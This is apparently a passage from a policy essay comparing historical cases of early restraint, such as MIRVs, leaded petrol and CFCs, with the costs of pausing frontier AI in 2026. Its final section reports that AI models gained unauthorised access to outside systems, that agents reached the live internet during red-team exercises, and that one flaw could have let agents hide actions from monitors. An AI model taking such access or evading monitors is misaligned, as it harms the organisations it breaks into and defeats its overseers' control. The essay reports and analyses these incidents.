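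The United States publicly justified MIRVs by saying the extra warheads would get through Soviet missile defences. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited those defences, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs. If defences had been the real reason, the treaty should at least have slowed the programme.

Officials also defended MIRVs as bargaining leverage. The Soviet Union had not yet tested such a weapon, and the officials expected it to make concessions to stop the American one. But the more useful the new missiles looked, the less the Pentagon wanted to trade them away. At SALT in April 1970, the United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment, verified by inspectors. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed tests and required no inspectors. The American plan would have kept the Soviet Union behind, while the Soviet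 plan would have let it catch up in testing. Each side could easily have predicted that the other would refuse.

The American tests had made inspectors necessary. Radar and other sensors can detect a missile releasing its warheads in flight, so in early 1968 each country could have checked a ban on testing from a distance. Once a country had finished testing, it could fit the warheads out of sight. A satellite photograph of a closed silo does not show whether the missile inside carries one warhead or three, and Moscow had rejected on-site inspection since the test-ban talks. Verification was therefore the condition that failed, and it was lost while officials were still debating. An agreement in 1968 would have been difficult anyway, because the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August led President Johnson to call off the planned arms talks. But a temporary American halt to testing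 would have preserved the chance to agree on a ban that each country could check from a distance.

The SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but set no limit on warheads, which encouraged both sides to put more warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and soon began deploying them on missiles larger than the American ones. By the late 1970s American officials feared that these Soviet missiles could destroy most of the Minuteman force in a first strike. Henry Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

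### Leaded petrol, 1924 to 1926

Foreign rivalry was not an obstacle to restricting leaded petrol. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented engine knock, which occurs when the fuel ignites too early. A penny's worth treated a gallon. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Thomas Midgley, the chemist in charge, who later invented CFCs, calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could capture a fifth of the market and bring in about $36 million a year. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. DuPont, a part-owner of General Motors, also manufactured it.

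Workers making the additive began dying in September 1923, according to Kovarik, but the public noticed only in October 1924, when five men died within a week at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The victims hallucinated, often about insects, and some were put in straitjackets. Needleman and Gee put the deaths at about a dozen, while Kovarik's figures for three sites add up to at least 19. On 30 October 1924, Midgley poured a clear liquid over his hands in front of reporters to persuade them that the additive was harmless. He blamed the deaths on workers who had ignored instructions. According to Kovarik, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

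The deaths were a focusing event, but they drew attention to the factories. The companies argued that concentrated lead had killed careless workers and that the diluted product could not hurt anyone in the street. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, saw that the danger to the public would develop slowly. He told a federal conference in Washington in May 1925 that lead poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Safer factories could end the visible deaths without reducing this slower harm.

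The conference lasted less than seven hours. The doctors wanted the companies to prove that leaded petrol was safe before selling more of it. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's medical school, said the evidence already showed a hazard to the public. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, asked how anybody could control its use across a whole country. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation replied that the additive was an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the nation should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated.

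In about seven months the committee examined 252 drivers, garage workers and factory employees. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the government regulated the product properly. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the Public Health Service to keep studying the question. The Service never did, but it recommended a limit on the lead in each gallon, which Ethyl quickly accepted, and sales resumed. For the next 40 years the companies paid for all the research on the additive. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director and a university professor, did much of it. He maintained that some lead in the body was natural and that the public absorbed far too little to be harmed.

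Rosner and Markowitz argue in *A 'Gift of God'?* that officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the hazard to protect two growing industries. There is direct evidence of this. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was secretly a paid consultant to Ethyl, declared leaded petrol safe at the conference. A week earlier he had written privately that he could agree with the case for ending its public use, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

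The companies told the conference that they had no alternative, although they knew this was false. General Motors had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and in 1921 Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol. A Commerce Department report printed days before the conference showed that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used such blends. Standard Oil sold petrol mixed with benzene, though this later turned out to cause cancer. The Surgeon General had intended to spend two or three days on alternatives, but the conference dropped the subject.

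The cost of switching to alcohol is less clear. A blend needed 10 to 20 per cent alcohol by volume, compared with a few grams of lead in each gallon. Midgley had put the price of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while Ford, a competitor of General Motors, told a committee member that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents. Motorists might have paid somewhat more for petrol. But alcohol was certainly in use as a substitute, so it passes the test in the first section.

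The missing condition was industry acceptance. General Motors held patents on the use of lead in petrol, whereas any distiller could sell alcohol. If the government had banned lead, the profits would have gone to farmers, distillers and rival oil companies. In the 1980s, by contrast, DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs itself. A few large firms dominated both markets, which made it easier to agree on a treaty in the 1980s but in the 1920s helped the Ethyl partners present a common case to officials and pay for the science.

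Ethyl later refused to let dealers distribute its lead additive at wholesale if they put substitutes such as alcohol or benzene in their other fuels. It kept this policy until it lost an antitrust case. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop telling customers that leaded petrol was dangerous.

The weakness of the federal government made all this easier. The Surgeon General could call a conference and appoint a committee, but he could not ban a fuel. The Public Health Service could only advise Ethyl, whereas in the 1970s NIH could at least withhold grants from scientists who broke its rules. By the middle of that decade, when the phase-out began, cars in the United States were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year.

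### Delay and false alarms

Leaded petrol is one of more than twenty histories in *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Most concern warnings that governments ignored. The agency blames delay on the novelty of the problems, poorly evaluated information, opposition from companies and established scientists, and institutions that prefer the status quo and the short term. In the second volume's chapters on health hazards, it found more than enough evidence to have acted much earlier. It had already suggested in 2001 that a lack of political will to act when costs and benefits conflicted mattered even more than a lack of information.

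Its recommendations include comparing alternatives before approving a product, paying for long-term monitoring and keeping regulators independent of interested companies. American officials did none of these over leaded petrol. According to PreventionWeb's summary of the second volume, people now adopt technologies faster, so risks can spread before society understands them. The summary also identifies five stories in which a quick response to early warnings brought benefits. The volumes cannot show how often governments miss warnings, because the editors mostly selected cases of missed warnings.

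The obvious objection is that governments acting on every early warning would often restrict harmless things. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

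- the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu;
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin;
- American limits on irradiating food;
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the dispute was about the side effects of a remedy.

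Swine flu was the most harmful of the four. After twelve soldiers fell ill at a base in New Jersey and one died, President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines. About 40 million people were vaccinated, the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the federal disease centre apparently rejected this because distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. His concern was reasonable, since in 1957 an epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine reached people.

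Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not prevent justified precaution. Their count supports the weaker conclusion that critics have greatly exaggerated the number of proven false alarms. They found four among 88 cases, but the list contains only rules and scares that somebody had attacked, so this is not the failure rate of precautionary rules. The result also depends on how they treat unsettled cases. If all of these had led to regulation and the risks had proved unreal, more than a third of the list would be false alarms. A critic writing for Cambridge Network considered their definition of a false alarm narrow and partly subjective.

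A false alarm also does less harm if officials can easily loosen the rule when the evidence changes, as NIH did with its rules for recombinant DNA.

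## What the cases have in common and how much they prove

The three failures are a check on the conditions from the first section. A condition that was just as common when governments did nothing can hardly explain on its own why they acted at other times. The table shows where each condition stood on the day of the decision. In five of the eight cases the state ran the dangerous activity, so the industry acceptance column records whether the armed forces had accepted restraint. For recombinant DNA it records the researchers' view. An asterisk means the mark is open to dispute.

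| Decision | Acted? | Low cost or substitute | Industry acceptance | Expert agreement | Focusing event | Security framing | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, September 1963 | Yes | Present | Present* | Partial | Present | Present | Present |
| CFCs, September 1987 | Yes | Present* | Present* | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial* |
| Recombinant DNA, June 1976 | Yes | Present* | Present | Present* | Absent | Absent | Partial |
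| Biological weapons, November 1969 | Yes | Present | Absent | Present | Present* | Partial* | Absent |
| Swedish bomb, August 1968 | Yes | Present* | Partial* | Absent | Absent | Present | Present* |
| Hydrogen bomb, January 1950 | No | Partial* | Absent | Present* | Present* | Absent | Present |
| Multiple warheads, April 1970 | No | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent* |
| Leaded petrol, January 1926 | No | Present* | Absent | Partial* | Present | Absent | Present |

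The disputed marks rest on these reasons:

- Low cost or substitute: Industry could credibly promise replacements for half of CFC use, though not for all of it. Biologists had secure laboratories in 1976 but few of the weakened bacteria. Swedish officials judged the loss small, partly because they believed in an American guarantee that nobody had given. In 1950 the scientific advisers thought atomic bombs were enough and the Joint Chiefs did not. Alcohol worked for motorists but would have earned the owners of the lead patents much less.
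- Industry acceptance: The Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban after the signing but before the Senate vote. DuPont supported a CFC treaty while some European producers still resisted. Swedish commanders had stopped demanding a bomb but had not come out against one.
- Expert agreement: Only a few prominent biologists voted against the Asilomar statement. Oppenheimer's committee unanimously opposed a crash programme, although it split over what to promise and Teller lobbied against it. In 1926 the official medical committee found no grounds for banning leaded petrol, despite the warnings of Henderson and Hamilton.
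- Focusing event: Nerve gas killed the sheep near Dugway, but the public anger extended to germs. The Soviet test of 1949 counts even though it made Americans want the hydrogen bomb, because the test for this condition asks only whether a sudden event had occurred.
- Security framing: Nixon needed nobody's consent in 1969. He presented the renunciation to the Senate as a gain in security only in 1972.
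- Verification: Governments relied on each country's own figures for CFCs. Nuclear inspectors can check declared plants but may miss secret ones. Sensors could have policed a ban on testing multiple warheads in early 1968, but by April 1970 the American tests had largely ended that chance.

### Which conditions separate the two groups

The next table counts only the full marks. The ratio is the share of the five successes that had a condition, divided by the share of the three failures that had it. A ratio of 1 means the condition was equally common in both groups.

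| Condition | Successes | Failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost or substitute | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 3.0 |
| Industry acceptance | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Undefined (division by zero) |
| Security framing | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Undefined (division by zero) |
| Expert agreement | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1.2 |
| Focusing event | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.9 |
| Verification | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.6 |

Expert warnings don't distinguish the cases where governments acted early from those where they didn't, because qualified people gave a credible warning in all eight. The experts were hardly more likely to agree with each other when governments acted. Oppenheimer's committee failed to prevent a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, even though its members were more united against the programme than American weapons scientists later were in support of the test ban.

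Focusing events also appear in both groups, and their effect seems to depend on what people notice. The discovery of the ozone hole made people worry about CFCs. After the Soviet atomic test, Americans worried about a rival, and after the deaths at the lead plants, people worried about factory safety. Sweden and the NIH acted without any such event.

Every success had a substitute or a tolerable cost, while only one failure fully met this condition. For ozone, there is also evidence that the low cost influenced the decision. DeCanio (2003) concluded in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that economic arguments played a significant role in the American decision to lead the international effort.

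Dominant actors who could gain from restraint also appear mainly in the successful cases. Maxwell and Briscoe showed that DuPont expected better profits from replacements than from CFCs. The Joint Chiefs secured more underground testing, and the Swedish army and navy could keep money that a bomb would have diverted to the air force. In the failures, the Ethyl partners and the American armed services all expected to lose something they wanted if they accepted restraint.

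The leaded petrol case suggests a more exact condition, that the substitute must satisfy whoever has to give something up. All five successes roughly meet this condition, and none of the failures clearly does. But with only eight cases, anyone can separate the successes from the failures perfectly by adding qualifications after looking at them, so the condition would need to be tested on new cases.

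Industry acceptance and security framing seem to explain success even better, since no failure had either, but both are very close to the outcome they are supposed to explain. A president who has persuaded the Joint Chiefs to support a treaty has already done much of the work of getting it through the Senate. Security framing counts as present only if the people whose consent the leaders needed had accepted the argument, and by then they had practically agreed to restraint.

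Two comparisons within the cases are more informative than the table because less differed between the decisions, and in both the American government gave up what it could most easily do without. It banned CFCs in most spray cans, where cheap alternatives existed, but two years later failed to limit them in refrigerators, where they did not. In 1969, one group of officials gave up germ weapons, for which they saw little military use, but kept nerve gas, for which they saw some.

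### What happens without the failures

All five successes had a substitute, but we can't tell from the successes alone how much that matters. Substitutes would look decisive if none of the failures had one, but if all the failures did, substitutes would be equally common in both groups and the ratio would be 1.

The cases here were chosen because they succeeded, so they leave out failures with the same features. This problem is called selection on the outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, tested the arguments of three well-known political studies on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and each time reached a different conclusion from the original. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on qualitative research, argues that the bias matters even to researchers who do not want to generalise. For example, a historian who wanted only to explain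 the Montreal Protocol could still give too much credit to a condition that was equally common when treaties failed.

Geddes questioned Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help cause social revolutions. Examples of threatened countries that had no revolution can refute only the claim that threats always cause one. Testing the weaker claim that threats make revolution more likely requires comparing how often revolutions occur with and without a threat. Most claims about the conditions for early action are of this weaker kind.

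Successes alone can still test whether a condition is necessary. *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (Dion 2011), a translation of an article first published in English in 1998, defends selecting cases by their outcome for this purpose. Five of the six conditions are not necessary by this test, because each was absent from at least one success. Only the combined condition, a low cost or a substitute, was present in every success.

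The presence of this condition in all five successes is stronger evidence that it matters if the condition is rare among dangerous technologies in general. If half of them have a substitute or a tolerable loss from restraint, all five successes would meet the condition by chance about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If four in five do, this would happen about 33 per cent of the time. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because the condition is broad enough to include cases in which officials merely judged the loss small.

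Survivorship bias arises even earlier, when some cases vanish from the record before anyone can choose them. Waldner and Smith's *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* shows that even a data set covering all existing countries can mislead if the factor under study affected which countries survived. Something similar happens with cases of restraint. Governments celebrate the anniversaries of the Montreal Protocol, but a ministry that quietly refused to fund a dangerous project may have left only a memo, and few people remember a committee that considered a restriction and dropped it.

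The cases people remember are still useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, argues that nuclear history can supply concepts, warn against approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals respectable, even though AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. A single success shows that restraint is possible, but not how often governments manage it.

### How much one mark can change

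The ratio of 3.0 for substitutes depends on a few disputed judgements.

| Change to the coding | Successes with a substitute | Failures with a substitute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 3.0 |
| Leave out the failures | 5 of 5 | Unknown | Cannot be calculated |
| Count atomic bombs as a full substitute for the hydrogen bomb | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1.5 |
| Count Sweden's assumed guarantee as only partial | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 2.4 |
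| Count alcohol as no substitute for lead | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Undefined (division by zero) |

Oppenheimer's committee would have chosen the third line, which halves the ratio, and the Ethyl Corporation the last, which makes substitutes look like a perfect predictor. Choosing different cases has just as large an effect. Adding the spray-can ban to the successes, and the failed 1980 limit on CFCs and the decision to keep nerve gas to the failures, would make the count 6 of 6 against 1 of 5, a ratio of 5.

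Even a correct ratio would not show how likely a government with a substitute is to act early. The eight cases include more successes than failures only because they were hand-picked, so the share of cases with a substitute that ended in restraint (five of six, or 83 per cent) is not a reliable estimate of that chance. Suppose democracies act early on one credible warning in ten. Out of 100 warnings, there would be 10 successes, all with a substitute, and 90 failures, 30 of them with a substitute. A government with a substitute would then act early in 10 cases out of 40, or 25 per cent of the time.

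These eight hand-picked cases illustrate the logic, but they can't be used to estimate how much any condition matters. Eight would be too few even if they had been drawn at random. Only two of the cases lacked a full substitute, and both were failures. If substitutes had no connection with the outcome, both cases would still be among the three failures about 11 per cent of the time, since 3 of the 28 possible pairs consist of two failures. With six conditions to try, one could easily fit this well by chance.

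### Late substitutes, easy memories and missing disasters

A substitute may be the result of a rule. Dugoua found that research on CFC replacements more than doubled after the Montreal Protocol. Marking each condition as it stood on the day of the decision excludes those later inventions, but a company may still promise a substitute, or stop opposing a rule, because it expects the rule. DuPont supported a treaty partly in response to the threat of a stricter American law, so the mark for industry acceptance in 1987 partly reflects the regulation it is meant to explain.

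People also remember successes as easier than they were. In 2002 The New York Times attributed the protocol's success largely to substitutes that were "readily available", an explanation Dugoua disputes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the treaty had moved industry in directions that "had been considered impossible" two years earlier, though he cited only press articles as evidence. Pielke holds that innovation came before the treaty. Some of this disagreement comes from where each account begins. Pielke remarks that David Doninger of the environmental group NRDC started his in 1986, by which time Pielke thinks substitutes already existed. The same treaty looks much harder to achieve in an account that starts with the defeated proposal of 1980.

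CFC production was also growing just before the agreement. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, report that world output of the two main CFCs fell by an average of 3.5 per cent a year between 1974 and 1982, then rose by 6.2 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987. Because governments expected to measure future cuts from a baseline, producers had a reason to raise output before the baseline was set. The study found signs that they did so, and a net increase in world production. Its evidence is limited because, with the data available, it had to treat all producers outside the United States as a single producer.

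Hindsight probably makes the low-cost marks more generous for the successes than for the failures, which inflates the ratio. If Truman had decided against the hydrogen bomb, for example, historians might now describe atomic bombs as the obvious substitute.

The last problem is that a rule that worked is hard to distinguish from one that was never needed, because the feared harm does not occur in either case. The CFC rules were clearly needed, since scientists could measure the damage already under way, but the rules for recombinant DNA may have been largely unnecessary. Without the recombinant DNA case, full expert agreement would appear in one of four successes and one of three failures, and its ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.75. The ratio for substitutes would stay at 3.

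The failures are uncertain in a similar way. Leaded petrol poisoned people on a huge scale, and fallout from testing hydrogen bombs injured some, but nobody has used a hydrogen bomb or a missile with several nuclear warheads in war. The United States certainly declined to restrain either weapon, but whether that was wrong depends partly on how close these weapons have brought the world to a catastrophe that has not happened.

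### Whether democracy explains the pattern

Democracies made all eight decisions, so democracy cannot explain why five ended in restraint and three did not. Democracy might still make early action more likely than dictatorship does, and economists have looked for such an effect in CFC policy.

*Political Institutions and Pollution Control* (Congleton, 1992) compares the environmental rules that a typical voter and an authoritarian ruler would choose. A ruler who fears losing power has a shorter time horizon, which favours weak rules on problems that develop slowly. His larger share of national income could push him either way, because he bears more of the cost of regulation but is also rich enough to want a cleaner environment.

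Congleton tested these ideas with data from 1988, measuring democracy by Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. In separate estimates that controlled for other differences between countries, he found that democracies were more likely to sign the two ozone treaties but also emitted more CFCs and methane.

A serious objection to Congleton's finding about signatures is that it may reflect being a rich country with a CFC problem rather than political freedom. Neumayer (2002), in *Do democracies exhibit stronger international environmental commitment?*, points out that 18 of the 29 parties to the Montreal Protocol in 1988 were developed countries, all of them democracies. Ozone depletion was at first mainly a rich-country concern, and most developing countries were waiting to see what the rich ones would offer them. Neumayer's own study covered four later agreements,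 including the 1992 amendment to the protocol, and found that democracies were more likely to sign or ratify such agreements, even when he left out the developed countries. This is better evidence, but it concerns who had joined by about 2000, long after the first binding rules.

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, studied how much countries reduced their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989. They assumed that each country would cut as much as suited it, given what the others were doing. From this they predicted that cuts would rise almost in proportion to national income, after allowing for differences in how much countries wanted to protect the ozone layer. Their measures of this wish included political and civil freedom and latitude. The cuts fitted the prediction, and freer countries cut more. Murdoch and Sandler called the effect of freedom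 significant, while Neumayer calls it only marginally significant.

*The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), an earlier version of the work, suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the emissions expected with and without cooperation.

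The emissions data are also in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that Murdoch and Sandler had relied largely on gap-filling estimates that overstated the cuts. When he used the figures that countries had reported to the United Nations, the simple relationship with income disappeared. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had responded to the older figures. This is a reasonable defence of the data as a record of what governments believed, but not as a measure of what they had cut. Wagner criticised the income result, but the result for political freedom depends on the same doubtful figures.

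In climate policy, democracy is also linked more clearly to promises than to results. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, by Bättig and Bernauer, covered 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracy increased political commitment to limiting climate change but had no similarly clear effect on emissions.

Democracies also differed widely from one another, and none of this explains why. After the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned non-essential CFC sprays, the European Community promised in 1980 only to cap its production capacity and cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30 per cent. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on non-essential sprays. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), the Community still preferred a capacity cap when formal talks began in 1986, in line with the views of its industry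 and of Britain, France and Italy. All three countries were democracies with free newspapers and competitive elections, so the position of their chemical producers explains their reluctance better than their political system does.

Democracy alone does not explain nuclear restraint either, since it has had no consistent effect on which countries seek nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the test ban, while democratic France refused and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. Openness may matter more after governments have agreed to restraint. When the CIA secretly kept toxins that Nixon had ordered destroyed, a Senate committee exposed it within six years, whereas the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

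## Frontier AI: the cost of restraint and possible substitutes

In all five successes, the government had a substitute or expected to lose little through restraint. Whether frontier AI meets this condition depends on what developers would have to give up. They would lose very little by accepting audits and reporting incidents. They would lose more by delaying a particular model, and halting work on more capable systems would take away the growth that investors have paid for.

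The best financial evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which had to publish its accounts when it went public in November 2026. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. By 31 October, its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $81 billion, according to company filings cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Figures for its main rival, OpenAI, are less reliable. In September, Axios reported annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

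### Audits and incident reports

An audit takes staff time and some computing, and the developer has to accept the discomfort of letting outsiders examine its systems. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If audits and reports cost it $100 million a year, which is a guess on the high side, that would equal about thirteen hours of revenue. The same cost would be a bigger burden for small companies, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

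Industry groups quote much larger sums. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an estimate by CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it doesn't show how much an audit would cost.

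Audits can even save a developer trouble. In a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But an audit does not stop anyone from building anything, and it can miss the danger. After Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers, Anthropic admitted that its own checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". (Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions.)

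### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, mostly after their models broke into other organisations' systems. These pauses were voluntary, so they do not count as early action, but they are the most direct evidence of what is lost when work is delayed. The details below come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

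| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to its practice tasks; most new product features | About a month for the tasks; until early summer for most product teams | Tasks returned after repair and review; Anthropic had flagged over 10 per cent of them |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk practice tasks | Several weeks for the tasks | The tests and most training; some high-risk tasks were still on hold on 31 August |
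| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The large run; some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Both, from 1 October, with training cut off from the internet |

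None of these pauses was a general halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations in August. Both companies kept selling their existing models. The September pause was broader but shorter. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it used the pause to let teams of agents attack its defences, and that some of them reached the live internet.

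OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This was probably a larger sacrifice than two weeks of training, because the model was nearly ready to sell. OpenAI was still selling the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, and by late October the blogger thezvi was looking ahead to version 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

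OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the effect on sales. In the second quarter, its product teams had paused most new features, and it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, more than double the first quarter's (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). However, customers were buying models and features finished earlier, so a slower spring might reduce sales only later.

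Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter. thezvi attributes this largely to customers finding its models less useful than its rivals', but notes claims that demand also dips in summer. If he is right, the main cost of a delay is the business lost to competitors in the meantime.

Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough idea of how large that cost might be. Its annual run rate rose by $10 billion in October, so monthly revenue grew by about $830 million. If a delay cost the company one month of such growth and it never caught up, it would earn about $10 billion less over the following year. If it caught up within a month, it would lose less than $1 billion. Both figures assume that all of the growth depends on new models, which is too pessimistic, but neither counts customers lost for good.

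So these companies can afford a delay of a few weeks, at least when their rivals are also slowing down. But they choose when to pause and can resume when pausing becomes too expensive, so the pauses we observe are probably the less expensive ones. A regulator that delayed a model for six months would be requiring something neither company has tried.

### Why Anthropic changed its pledge

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might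 end up less safe.

Anthropic's position now resembles DuPont's on CFCs, which was to accept limits that also applied to its competitors. In June Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports this statement alongside the company's plans to sell shares. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

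The argument is reasonable for a long pause, because a company that falls a year behind might lose both its customers and its influence. It is weaker for a short pause, since Anthropic paused some of its riskiest training for several weeks that summer without its rivals agreeing to do the same. The new condition also removes the promise in a close race, when it would matter most because developers take the greatest risks. OpenAI has since said it will respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it will decide for itself when to do so.

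### The cost of a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a halt. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Some existing models exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms and keep all large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities. People could still use current AI systems.

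Under such an agreement, Anthropic would therefore keep its existing products, and its sales might even grow as more businesses adopted them, but it would lose the prospect of better ones. Investors valued it at nearly $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading, about 22 times its run rate, which makes sense only if they expect it to become far larger. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Ten years of revenue at October's rate would come to $810 billion, so even with no other expenses it would have to draw on its cash to pay these bills. When Tully examined the main contracts in October, Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of them by value.

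CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas frontier models are nearly all of Anthropic's. A halt to frontier development would also cause losses well beyond the developers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that AI stocks have accounted for nearly three quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Many voters would see their retirement savings fall before the next election.

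Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets and mean giving up beneficial uses of AI and the American lead. They think this is worthwhile because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. If they are right about the danger, the losses from a halt would be small compared with the harm it prevented. But in the historical cases the people who had to stop could bear the loss, and a halt to frontier AI does not meet that condition. A halt by the United States alone would be even harder to defend, since Scher and colleagues estimate that it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

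### What could replace more capable general models

One possible substitute that would reduce these losses is narrow AI, which is built for a particular job in science or medicine. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, two of whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. There is strong evidence that such systems work, and they could preserve some of the most valuable benefits of AI. They would not replace what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, because a business cannot use AlphaFold to write software or review a contract. Narrow AI would therefore serve some of the people who benefit from AI but not the companies that would have to stop, much as alcohol suited motorists but not the owners of the lead patents.

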